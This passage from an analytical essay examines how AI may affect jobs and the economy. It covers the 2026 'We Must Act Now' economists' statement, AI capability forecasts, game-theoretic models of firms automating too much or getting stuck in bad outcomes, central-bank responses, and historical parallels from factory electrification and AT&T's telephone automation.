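The economists' version of this view reached a wide public on 13 July 2026, when Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, released "We Must Act Now". The short statement warns that AI might become far more powerful within ten years, and that the economy might then change more than it did in the Industrial Revolution, and much faster. It lists large-scale job loss among the possible risks and higher living standards among the possible gains. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects now and to build institutions, incentives and safeguards that direct AI towards complementing people.

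More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories include Paul Krugman on the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, former policymakers such as Gina Raimondo and Gita Gopinath, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* also lists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, AI pioneers who publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

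So many people could agree because the statement commits them to very little. It qualifies every claim about the future with "may" or "could", and Silicon Canals notes that it does not forecast net employment, set a timetable for AI's capabilities or estimate who would receive the gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, describes it as a demand for better ways to see what is happening, from people who admit they cannot yet see it. Someone who thinks mass job loss is unlikely can sign it without contradiction. In August, Brynjolfsson himself said there was still no sign of economy-wide job destruction, though he expected effects on entry-level jobs. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) relayed his remarks from the Washington Post.

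The signatories also want different things. Tawil, mapping the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, places Korinek among the "alarmed" and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, among the "patient" with Narayanan and Kapoor. Acemoglu signed because he wants to redirect AI. He wrote on X that the current focus on artificial general intelligence is, "in all but name", a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Other signatories include the chief economists of two companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

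Noah Smith, an economics blogger, refused to sign because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were, as he explained in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). He feared what he called the politician's fallacy, in which people agree that something must be done and then accept whatever measure someone proposes next. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the piece, called the point very fair. Andrew McAfee, who has written about the subject with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, also declined to sign and instead edited the letter in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

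John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution rejected steering AI altogether. In posts quoted by Axios, he objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. His objection is strong against attempts to choose what kinds of AI get built. It has less force against collecting better data or designing unemployment insurance to expand faster, neither of which requires predicting how the technology will develop.

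The signatures on the statement are also weak evidence of what economists expect for jobs. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on employment for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (listed as Furman, 2026). Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. The sample is small, and "no net change" could still involve severe disruption. If AI eliminated five million jobs and created five million others in different cities and occupations, the net change would be zero, but millions of people would still need help.

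A separate panel from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, looked only a year ahead. Of its members, 52 per cent thought AI would be at least a mild drag on American employment, and 35 per cent expected a net gain. Yet on average the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.29 per cent in July 2026 to 4.38 per cent in June 2027. Most of these economists evidently expected a much smaller change than the transformation the statement describes.

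### The forecasts of late 2026

AI forecasters, by contrast, moved their dates sharply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made only slight further changes.

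In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, although the group urges companies and governments to do so.

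METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), was the largest single reason for the change. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which matches the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

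They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive by several methods, including these.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
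| Extension of self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, since much of the evidence comes from one company. METR called the 80 per cent a guess, and its published report omits the evidence for its claim that growth in computing power cannot explain the acceleration. Most tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has advanced rapidly on such tasks. In August, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason to distrust the model's precise dates.

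Earlier forecasts mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

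When Lifland and colleagues write of AI that can automate all white-collar work, however, they are describing what AI would be able to do. An insurer's staff could not infer from a date for that capability when their employer will use it. To predict the date of adoption as well, the AI Futures Project needs its further claim that very capable AI will remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

In Todd's comparison, forecasters underestimated AI's use at work by far less than its progress in mathematics. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. Most also expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and they were right. Revenue is the main exception among the economic forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected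 by December. Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year in September, when the scenario *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company. Customers were buying AI faster than even an aggressive scenario had assumed, although a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work around it.

The same distinction affects estimates of which jobs are at risk. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of occupations' exposure to AI. Measures of what AI could do in a job gave systematically higher figures than records of what people use it for, because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted it or would find it worth the cost. The five measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom a retraining programme would probably try to reach first.

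## The view that competition drives firms to automate too much

Narayanan and Kapoor treat coordination problems mostly as a cause of delay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the way firms depend on one another can also lead them to automate too much. In the two-firm game described earlier, each firm either automated or kept all its staff. In the full model, any number of firms choose what share of their tasks to automate, so we can calculate how large the excess automation is and what it depends on.

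### How much each firm automates

Several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each employs one worker per task. They all decide simultaneously how much to automate, knowing exactly how layoffs will affect spending.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 5 |
| *w* | Wage for one task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
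| *λ* | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | Share of lost wages that displaced workers get back through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | Spending the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| *k* | How steeply integration costs rise as a firm automates more | 1 |
| *α* | Share of tasks a firm automates | The firm's choice |

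In the example, a displaced worker loses 0.7 of a wage, after counting income from any new job or benefits, and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 0.35 of a wage in sales for each task it automates. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on these products.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *kα*. The firm also loses *ℓ/N* in sales, its share of the industry's loss. It stops when the saving no longer exceeds these two costs:

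*s* = *kα* + *ℓ/N*, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose together to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales, and each would automate a share of (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. This is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* less than the share each automates when it chooses alone. These formulas hold if both shares lie between 0 and 1.

Each of the five firms in the example counts only 0.07 of the 0.35 that the industry loses per automated task. Each automates 63 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them jointly. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of firms. Profit in the table is the gain over no automation, in wages per 100 tasks.

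| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gained | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2 | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A single firm bears the whole loss of sales that its automation causes, so it stops automating at the level that maximizes its profit. With very many firms, each ignores almost all of the loss it causes, and with these numbers they end up no richer than if nobody had automated, because integration costs and lower sales cancel out everything they saved on wages. Competition makes each firm less careful about the harm it does to demand in this case, although it normally stops firms from harming their customers.

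Even the single firm's choice costs workers about a quarter of their income. The joint optimum maximizes only profits, so anyone who also cares about wages would want less automation than that.

The integration cost *k* represents many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If better AI cut *k* from 1 to 0.7, the five firms would automate 90 per cent of their tasks, while the level that is best for them jointly would rise to only 50 per cent. The excess would grow from 28 percentage points to 40.

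### Whether firms could agree to hold back

As in the two-firm game, promises to stop at 35 per cent don't change the outcome, because a firm that fully trusts the others to keep their promises will still automate 63 per cent of its own tasks.

A binding contract could help even if one firm stayed out. If four of the five firms jointly decided how much to automate, each would automate 42 per cent of its tasks, and the fifth would stay at 63 per cent. The four would gain 4.4 wages per 100 tasks, twice what they gain with no contract. But the fifth would gain 8.1, so every firm would prefer to be the one that stayed out.

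The model has only one round of decisions, whereas real firms compete with the same rivals year after year. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) works out when a threat of retaliation can sustain restraint in games of this kind. In the five-firm example, each firm could threaten to automate 63 per cent of its tasks permanently if any rival automated more than 35 per cent. That threat would keep all five from exceeding 35 per cent if they valued next year's profit at more than half of this year's, which most firms surely do.

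Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such threats would work, because firms cannot easily see how much work their rivals have automated, investments in AI are hard to undo, and cheating is harder to spot among many firms. These objections are good for thousands of small accountancy practices but weaker for five large insurers that publish their staff numbers. The claim that no voluntary agreement can last is therefore probably too strong for industries with few firms, though those industries also have the least excess automation.

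### When each firm's choice depends on the others

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) presents a different model, in which law practices, design studios and accountants in one city all already use AI. Each must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists who work with AI or let AI take over much of the team's work.

A firm owes its team's salaries whether or not clients come, but it pays for AI by the job. The team also does better work, which lets the firm charge more and keep more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. A team is therefore worth having only when sales are high.

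Each firm's sales in turn depend on spending by other firms' staff, since an architect's employees hire lawyers and a lawyer's employees pay accountants. Fees for AI go to a supplier outside the city. In the simplest version of the model, the owners also live elsewhere, so the money they save on wages leaves the city too.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces two outcomes. A full team costs 100 a year, and automation cuts that to 20. After paying for AI, a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales, and an automated firm keeps 50. Clients elsewhere buy 170 of services from each firm, and local staff spend half their wages on local services. Sales per firm are then 220 if all firms keep their teams and 180 if they all automate. The table gives one firm's profit.

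| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its team** | 98 | 62 |
| **This firm automates** | 90 | 70 |

Each firm earns more by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns 98 when all keep their teams and 70 when all automate. If one firm in the automated city rebuilt its team alone, its profit would fall from 70 to 62.

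In the layoff trap, rivals' layoffs also reduce a firm's sales, but by the same amount whatever the firm does, so they do not affect its choice. In the city, low sales make a team less worthwhile, because the team earns the firm an extra 40 cents on each dollar of sales, while automating always saves 80 in wages. The two are equal when sales are 200, which happens when half the firms have teams. This is a true coordination failure, because firms would keep their teams if they trusted one another to do the same. Temporary help could therefore be enough to restore the teams, whereas in the layoff trap firms would go back to automating too much as soon as the help ended.

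Banerjee and Wang then ask which outcome a city would reach. Firms can reorganise only occasionally, so each must guess its sales until its next chance. Suppose that chance comes every two years on average, firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and switching costs nothing. In the invented city, the result then depends on expectations whenever between about 5 and 95 per cent of firms still have teams. Firms that expect the others to automate will automate too, and sales fall as they expected, but if they expect the others to rebuild their teams, they do the same and sales rise. The cost of hiring and training new teams narrows this range.

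Announcements could therefore influence whether firms automate. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If a city's firms believed such a forecast, they would have a reason to automate even if AI had not improved.

A small improvement in AI could also lead firms to automate. When profitability fluctuates at random and firms can reorganise very often, they settle on automation if teams are more profitable than automation only when more than half of firms have them. In the invented city, the threshold is exactly half. If automated firms kept 51 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 50, the threshold would rise to about 63 per cent, and firms would end up automating. Keeping teams would still be a stable outcome and a much more profitable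 one.

All this depends on automated firms paying a larger share of their sales for AI. Cheaper AI would not by itself remove this difference, because Banerjee and Wang assume that rivals offering a basic AI service would cut their prices in proportion. But if automated work became good enough, a firm would do better without a team even when sales were high. Its layoffs could still reduce sales for other firms in the city and push some of them to automate defensively.

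This account doesn't fit the insurer in the earlier examples well. The insurer sells policies across a whole country, so layoffs at nearby firms hardly affect its sales. The account better fits professional firms that depend on local clients.

### Several outcomes without lost customers

Expectations can also matter when demand plays no part. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, study an economy in which AI improves by learning from people at work and deteriorates as errors build up. Its capability stays level when learning exactly offsets the deterioration.

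For example, if AI deteriorates by 7 per cent a year and would improve by 10 per cent a year with everyone employed, its capability stays constant when 70 per cent of people have jobs. If it learned faster, at 12.5 per cent a year, its capability would stay constant with only 56 per cent employed. AI that learns faster would therefore replace more people before it ran short of people to learn from.

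The economy can settle in one of three ways: AI never takes off, it stops at a limited capability with higher unemployment, or it improves without end while people keep their jobs. Under some conditions, the same starting point can lead to either of the last two. If firms expect productivity to grow quickly, keeping a worker is worth more to them than replacing one with AI, so they keep their staff. AI keeps learning from those workers, and productivity grows as the firms expected. If firms expect slow growth, they replace workers, which leaves AI with fewer people to learn from, and productivity grows slowly.

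In Wang and Wong's model, with numbers chosen to match American data, AI stops improving at a limited level of capability. Productivity rises threefold, but employment falls by 23 per cent, with about half of that fall coming within five years. They find two possible outcomes only when replacing workers costs more or employers have more bargaining power. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that AI needs employed people to learn from. If developers can train AI on tasks with answers that a computer can check, falling employment would slow its progress much less.

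### What could replace the lost spending

The layoff trap and the reverse big push both depend on how much spending disappears when people lose their jobs. Half of workers' income is far too high for a single industry, since claims handlers spend much less than that on insurance. If they spent 2 per cent, the five firms would automate 69.7 per cent of their tasks, and the best joint level would be 68.6 per cent. Almost all the lost spending would fall on grocers, landlords and other businesses.

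Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model of one industry therefore understates the problem, since layoffs in each industry reduce sales in the others. They are right that the total loss is larger. But when losses spread across industries, an industry has almost nothing to gain from limiting automation on its own, so the argument has to be about the whole economy, where there are more ways to replace the lost spending.

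**New jobs.** The size of the problem depends on how fast displaced workers find comparable work. If they recovered 60 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30, the five firms would automate 66 per cent of their tasks, and the level best for them jointly would be 50 per cent. If workers recovered all their lost wages, the excess would disappear, and if they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little. In the invented city, the automated outcome stops being stable once displaced workers quickly recover half their lost earnings and spend them locally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers displaced in past layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

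Falling wages would also slow automation by reducing the saving from replacing people. If the wage in the five-firm example fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 44 per cent of their tasks, but the best joint level would fall to 22 per cent.

Owners receive part of what firms save and spend some of it on the firms' products. If they spent half their profits on the industry's products, the five firms would still automate 58 per cent. They probably spend much less than that. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates that a dollar increase in the value of AI companies' shares adds about 1.6 cents to consumption, because most shares belong to people who spend very little of any increase in their wealth.

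That estimate is for a dollar of share value, not a dollar of yearly profit. If shares are worth twenty times yearly profits, a lasting extra dollar of yearly profit adds $20 to their value and about 33 cents to yearly spending. This is far more than 1.6 cents, but probably much less than a displaced worker would have spent from a dollar of wages.

In Banerjee and Wang's model, local ownership can even make the problem worse. When residents own the firms, the wages firms save by automating stay in the city as dividends. But automated firms still send more of each dollar of sales to the AI supplier, and each dollar that leaves reduces local spending by more than it would without local ownership. Under some conditions, this widens the range of technologies for which both outcomes are stable.

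In the basic layoff trap model, each firm produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, so when customers spend less, prices fall but the quantity sold doesn't. Firms and displaced workers lose, but customers whose income comes from elsewhere get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, and they acknowledge that this misses the benefit of lower prices when AI raises output. Their claim that better AI makes excess automation worse is therefore about firms' profits, and living standards could still rise.

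Even so, some of the excess automation is waste. Fitting AI to a task uses resources, and if the person who used to do the task then has no other work, those resources have gone to replacing labor that was still available.

Exports protect a city from excessive automation because local layoffs do not reduce them. If outside clients bought 200 from each firm in the invented city instead of 170, each firm's sales would be 210 even if every firm automated, and each would want to rehire its team. Banerjee and Wang hold outside sales fixed because their city is small. If most cities automated at once, each would lose customers in the others. A country can rely on foreign buyers only as long as those buyers keep their incomes.

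Owners who do not spend their profits may invest them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an economy in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. At first, nobody invests. Wages fall from 60 per cent of national income to 5 per cent, people buy only slightly more in response to cheaper goods, and output falls by 48 per cent.

On the same numbers, output would start to shrink once wages fell below about 57 per cent of income, well before the extreme case of 5 per cent. To avoid contraction below that point, an economy would need other sources of demand that the simple version leaves out. Imas points to investment, new products that rich people will want, and governments that step in before output falls. He thinks contraction is unlikely, though weak demand could slow growth. In his extreme case, investment would have to rise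 from 15 per cent of output to more than half to make up for the lost demand.

AI investment is already supporting demand. The largest AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to it in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and this has pushed up the prices of memory chips and consumer electronics. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, adds that rising share prices have encouraged people to spend more. But companies build data centres before most of the layoffs that the centres might make possible, so strong demand during construction is weak evidence that demand will hold up afterwards.

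### Whether a central bank could make up the difference

When spending falls, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages people to spend and firms to invest. The layoff trap and reverse big push models leave out this response, but it is central to the model in Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026).

In their numerical example, advances in AI let firms automate more, and capital owners' share of national income rises from 40 to 43 per cent. Workers spend all their income and owners save much of theirs. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate fixed, total spending falls and output ends up 7 per cent lower. If it keeps everyone employed instead, output eventually rises by 10 per cent. Workers' consumption drops at first, because their share of income falls before productivity has grown much, but later rises above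 its starting level.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, each firm automates as much as it can whatever the others do, so knowing one another's plans would not help. The slump therefore results from an externality, as the layoff trap does, although Fornaro and Wolf call it a coordination failure. Interest rates work by replacing the lost spending that firms ignore.

In the five-firm example, a complete offset would reduce the spending lost per task to zero. The firms would then automate 70 per cent of their tasks, which would also maximise their joint profit. A successful central bank could thus remove the firms' reason to regret automating while more people lost their jobs. Those who found no comparable work would still be poorer, even if total spending recovered.

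The central bank might not succeed completely. One reason is that AI reduces firms' demand for labour, so at first they will employ everyone only if wages buy less than before. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise faster instead. The bank must then accept either higher inflation or higher unemployment for a time, even though productivity is growing.

While firms are investing heavily in AI, the economy needs higher interest rates. The other difficulty comes once the investment boom fades, because workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption and full employment then requires lower rates than before. A central bank can't cut its rate much below zero. Fornaro and Wolf start their example with a safe interest rate of only 0.5 per cent after inflation, so the bank soon reaches that limit and the economy stays below full employment. A country that started with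 higher rates could offset a larger fall in demand. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they suggest that governments could help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on it.

This is a serious objection to any claim that automation must shrink the whole economy, but it is weaker against the reverse big push. A central bank sets one interest rate for the country, and it would not cut that rate because accountants and architects in a few cities had lost their local clients. If the same thing happened in most cities, the bank would probably respond, and the cities' sales to outside customers could recover. The regional model therefore describes a harm that could last in particular places, but it does not show that a whole country would be stuck.

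Automation could also leave people poorer without weak demand. Bayraktar's model covers a whole economy with flexible prices, so there is no shortfall in demand for a central bank to correct. In one scenario, AI strongly displaces low-skilled workers and makes it harder for them to move up, existing equipment quickly becomes obsolete, and few households share in the profits. Consumption is then 51 per cent lower than it would be without automation. In another, productivity gains are larger and more widely shared, and consumption is 18 per cent higher. The first scenario is a deliberate stress test, but it shows that full employment and enough spending would not guarantee that automation made people better off.

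### The evidence so far

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offer no direct evidence that firms have automated too much, as their model defines it. They say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show. The layoffs at Block suggest that the firm expected to save money, but they don't measure how much its competitors lost when its former staff spent less. The reverse big push is also a theoretical result, and Bayraktar notes there is still too little detailed data linking AI use to changes in people's earnings.

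The layoff trap predicts that profits can fall across an industry while its firms replace large numbers of staff with AI. This would be unusual, because firms' profits normally rise or stay the same when a technology cuts costs. Lost demand would be one possible explanation for such a fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, which have to report a lot about their staff and revenue. But the lost demand should be small within any one industry whose workers spend little on its products, and lower profits there could simply mean that competition had forced firms to pass the savings on to customers.

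Local data could provide a cleaner test of the reverse big push. Researchers could compare similar law or accountancy firms in cities where large employers outside those professions had cut staff because of AI. If the theory is right, firms that depend on local clients should automate more than firms with clients elsewhere, even though both can buy the same AI at the same price. If the two groups automated at the same rate, local demand would probably not be driving automation.

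## Why earlier technologies took decades to change work

American manufacturers first ran machines with electric motors in about 1883, but motors did not supply most of their mechanical power until around 1920. Automatic telephone switching was invented in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, did not close its last manual exchange until 1978. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, whereas Korinek thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt. The older cases can help settle this disagreement only if the causes of those delays also apply to AI.

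### Why makers and users both hold back

A general-purpose technology yields little until its users also innovate. Cheaper electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories, and each redesigned factory enlarged the market for motors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, argue that when makers and users decide separately how much to invest, both invest too little and too late.

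Suppose an AI developer puts effort *x* into making a model better at insurance claims, and an insurer puts effort *y* into redesigning its claims desk. Together they create a gain of 4*x* + 4*y* + *xy*, in millions. The last term makes each side's effort worth more when the other side does more. The efforts cost *x*² and *y*².

| How they divide the gain | Developer's effort | Insurer's effort | Gain after costs |
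|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps all of it | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The insurer keeps all of it | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| They take half each | 1.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| They choose both efforts together | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With an equal split, each side makes only a third of the jointly best effort, because it bears the full cost of its effort but receives half of what the effort creates. Without the *xy* term, each would make half of the jointly best effort, so the dependence between the two kinds of work increases the shortfall.

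Changing the price of the model does not solve the problem. If the developer sells at cost, the insurer keeps the whole gain and has a full incentive to redesign its desk, but the developer earns nothing from its research. A higher price rewards the research but weakens the insurer's incentive to redesign. A contract that set out what each company must do would work if a court could enforce it, but the companies would have to specify work that nobody has done before.

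Trust does not solve this problem either, because each side can predict the other's choice perfectly and still stop innovating too early, as in the automation game. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model can have several stable outcomes, but even the best of them produces too little innovation.

One user's spending on a technology can also benefit others. An insurer that pays for a better model helps the hospitals and banks that buy it later, but the insurer has no reason to consider their benefit when deciding what to spend. A large buyer can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department ordered electronic components that manufacturers could not yet make, and bore some of the risk. IBM and the Bell System (AT&T's network of telephone companies) also paid for advances in microelectronics that other industries later used. A dominant firm can also coordinate everyone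 else's plans, but Bresnahan and Yin warn in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* that its control can later keep customers from choosing a better alternative.

The "too late" part of the argument comes from poor forecasts. A computer maker that knows what Intel's next chip will do can design part of its next machine before the chip exists. Without that knowledge, it has to wait for the chip, and Intel then has to wait to see what customers do with it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that each round then brings a smaller advance and both technologies end up at a lower level.

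The theory fits AI's users better than its developers, who have plenty of investment. An insurer that expects a much better model next year may postpone redesigning its claims desk to avoid doing the work twice. But if the new model could fit into the same redesigned process, the insurer would lose little by starting now. The theory doesn't include a length for the delay, so any estimate has to come from history.

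### How factories used electricity

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory in the age of steam. One engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran below the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

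At first manufacturers simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed for the people at the looms.

In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The owners of a new mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's plan for seventeen motors in 1893 although it was the most expensive bid. Separate motors let one department work late without turning the shafts in the others. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

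Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. Energy savings explain little of electricity's value to manufacturers. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so it saved less than 1 per cent of the total. Manufacturers gained much more from arranging machines in the order of the work and using overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and the firms that reported them had probably gained more than most.

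Despite these gains, factories were slow to adopt unit drive, partly because of the cost of the motors. A motor that drives a group of machines can be fairly small because the machines rarely all need full power at once. With unit drive, each motor must handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity. Many old factories also still worked well enough, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

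The electricity supply was also undeveloped at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century. The economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electrification in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), notes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902. The main components of a universal supply system were not ready until about 1902 or 1903. So about twenty of the forty years between the first factory motor and the productivity boom of the 1920s were spent partly on making electricity cheap and available.

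In Devine's figures, output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the productivity surge of 1919 to 1929. This supports the view that the gains came from factory redesign, although the association does not show how much of the surge would have happened anyway.

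### How AT&T automated its exchanges

AT&T had far fewer outsiders to deal with than factory owners, who relied on power companies and motor makers. It made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and had plenty of capital and sophisticated managers. Yet it took three decades to start replacing its telephone operators and almost six more to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

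| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger invents automatic switching |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials show no real savings over operators |
| 1917 | AT&T recommends automatic switching for large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | Dial service reaches 32 per cent of the Bell System |
| 1940 | It reaches 60 per cent |
| 1978 | The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island |

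A telephone operator connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. She also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know whom to ask for. AT&T had designed its handsets, directories, prices and buildings around operators' work. When it automated an exchange, it had to install new equipment, issue new telephones and numbers, find other ways to handle emergencies and billing, teach the public to dial, and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

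One obstacle to dial service was that callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this small change.

In a simple model, a firm may reject automation that would save money on the task itself. Suppose a service costs 85 when people do all the tasks, which fit together well. Automating only the switching saves 10 on that task but adds 15 because the rest of the work no longer fits with it, so the total cost rises to 90. Automating all the connected tasks lowers the cost to 65. A manager who tests one change at a time would conclude that the technology does not save money.

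AT&T owned both the equipment maker and the telephone companies, so it kept most of the gain from coordinating them and faced less of the problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. It did not know, however, which changes would work together, and it had to convince sceptical managers in its regional companies. Common ownership can remove the argument over who gets the gain, but somebody still has to find a workable design and get each department to change in the right order. An insurer that bought an AI developer would still have to work out how to run its claims desk.

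The full ninety years greatly overstate this organisational delay, since most Bell customers had dial service within about twenty years of the first installation in Norfolk. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, while a small town gained little from replacing its operators. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had introduced at least some automatic switching in 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, but in only 7 per cent of those ranked below 500th. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange closed.

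The cost of AI depends less on the customer's size than the cost of earlier technologies did. A two-person accountancy practice can subscribe to the same model as a bank, but it may not be able to pay someone to connect the model to its records. Small firms may therefore reorganise later than large ones, but probably not decades later.

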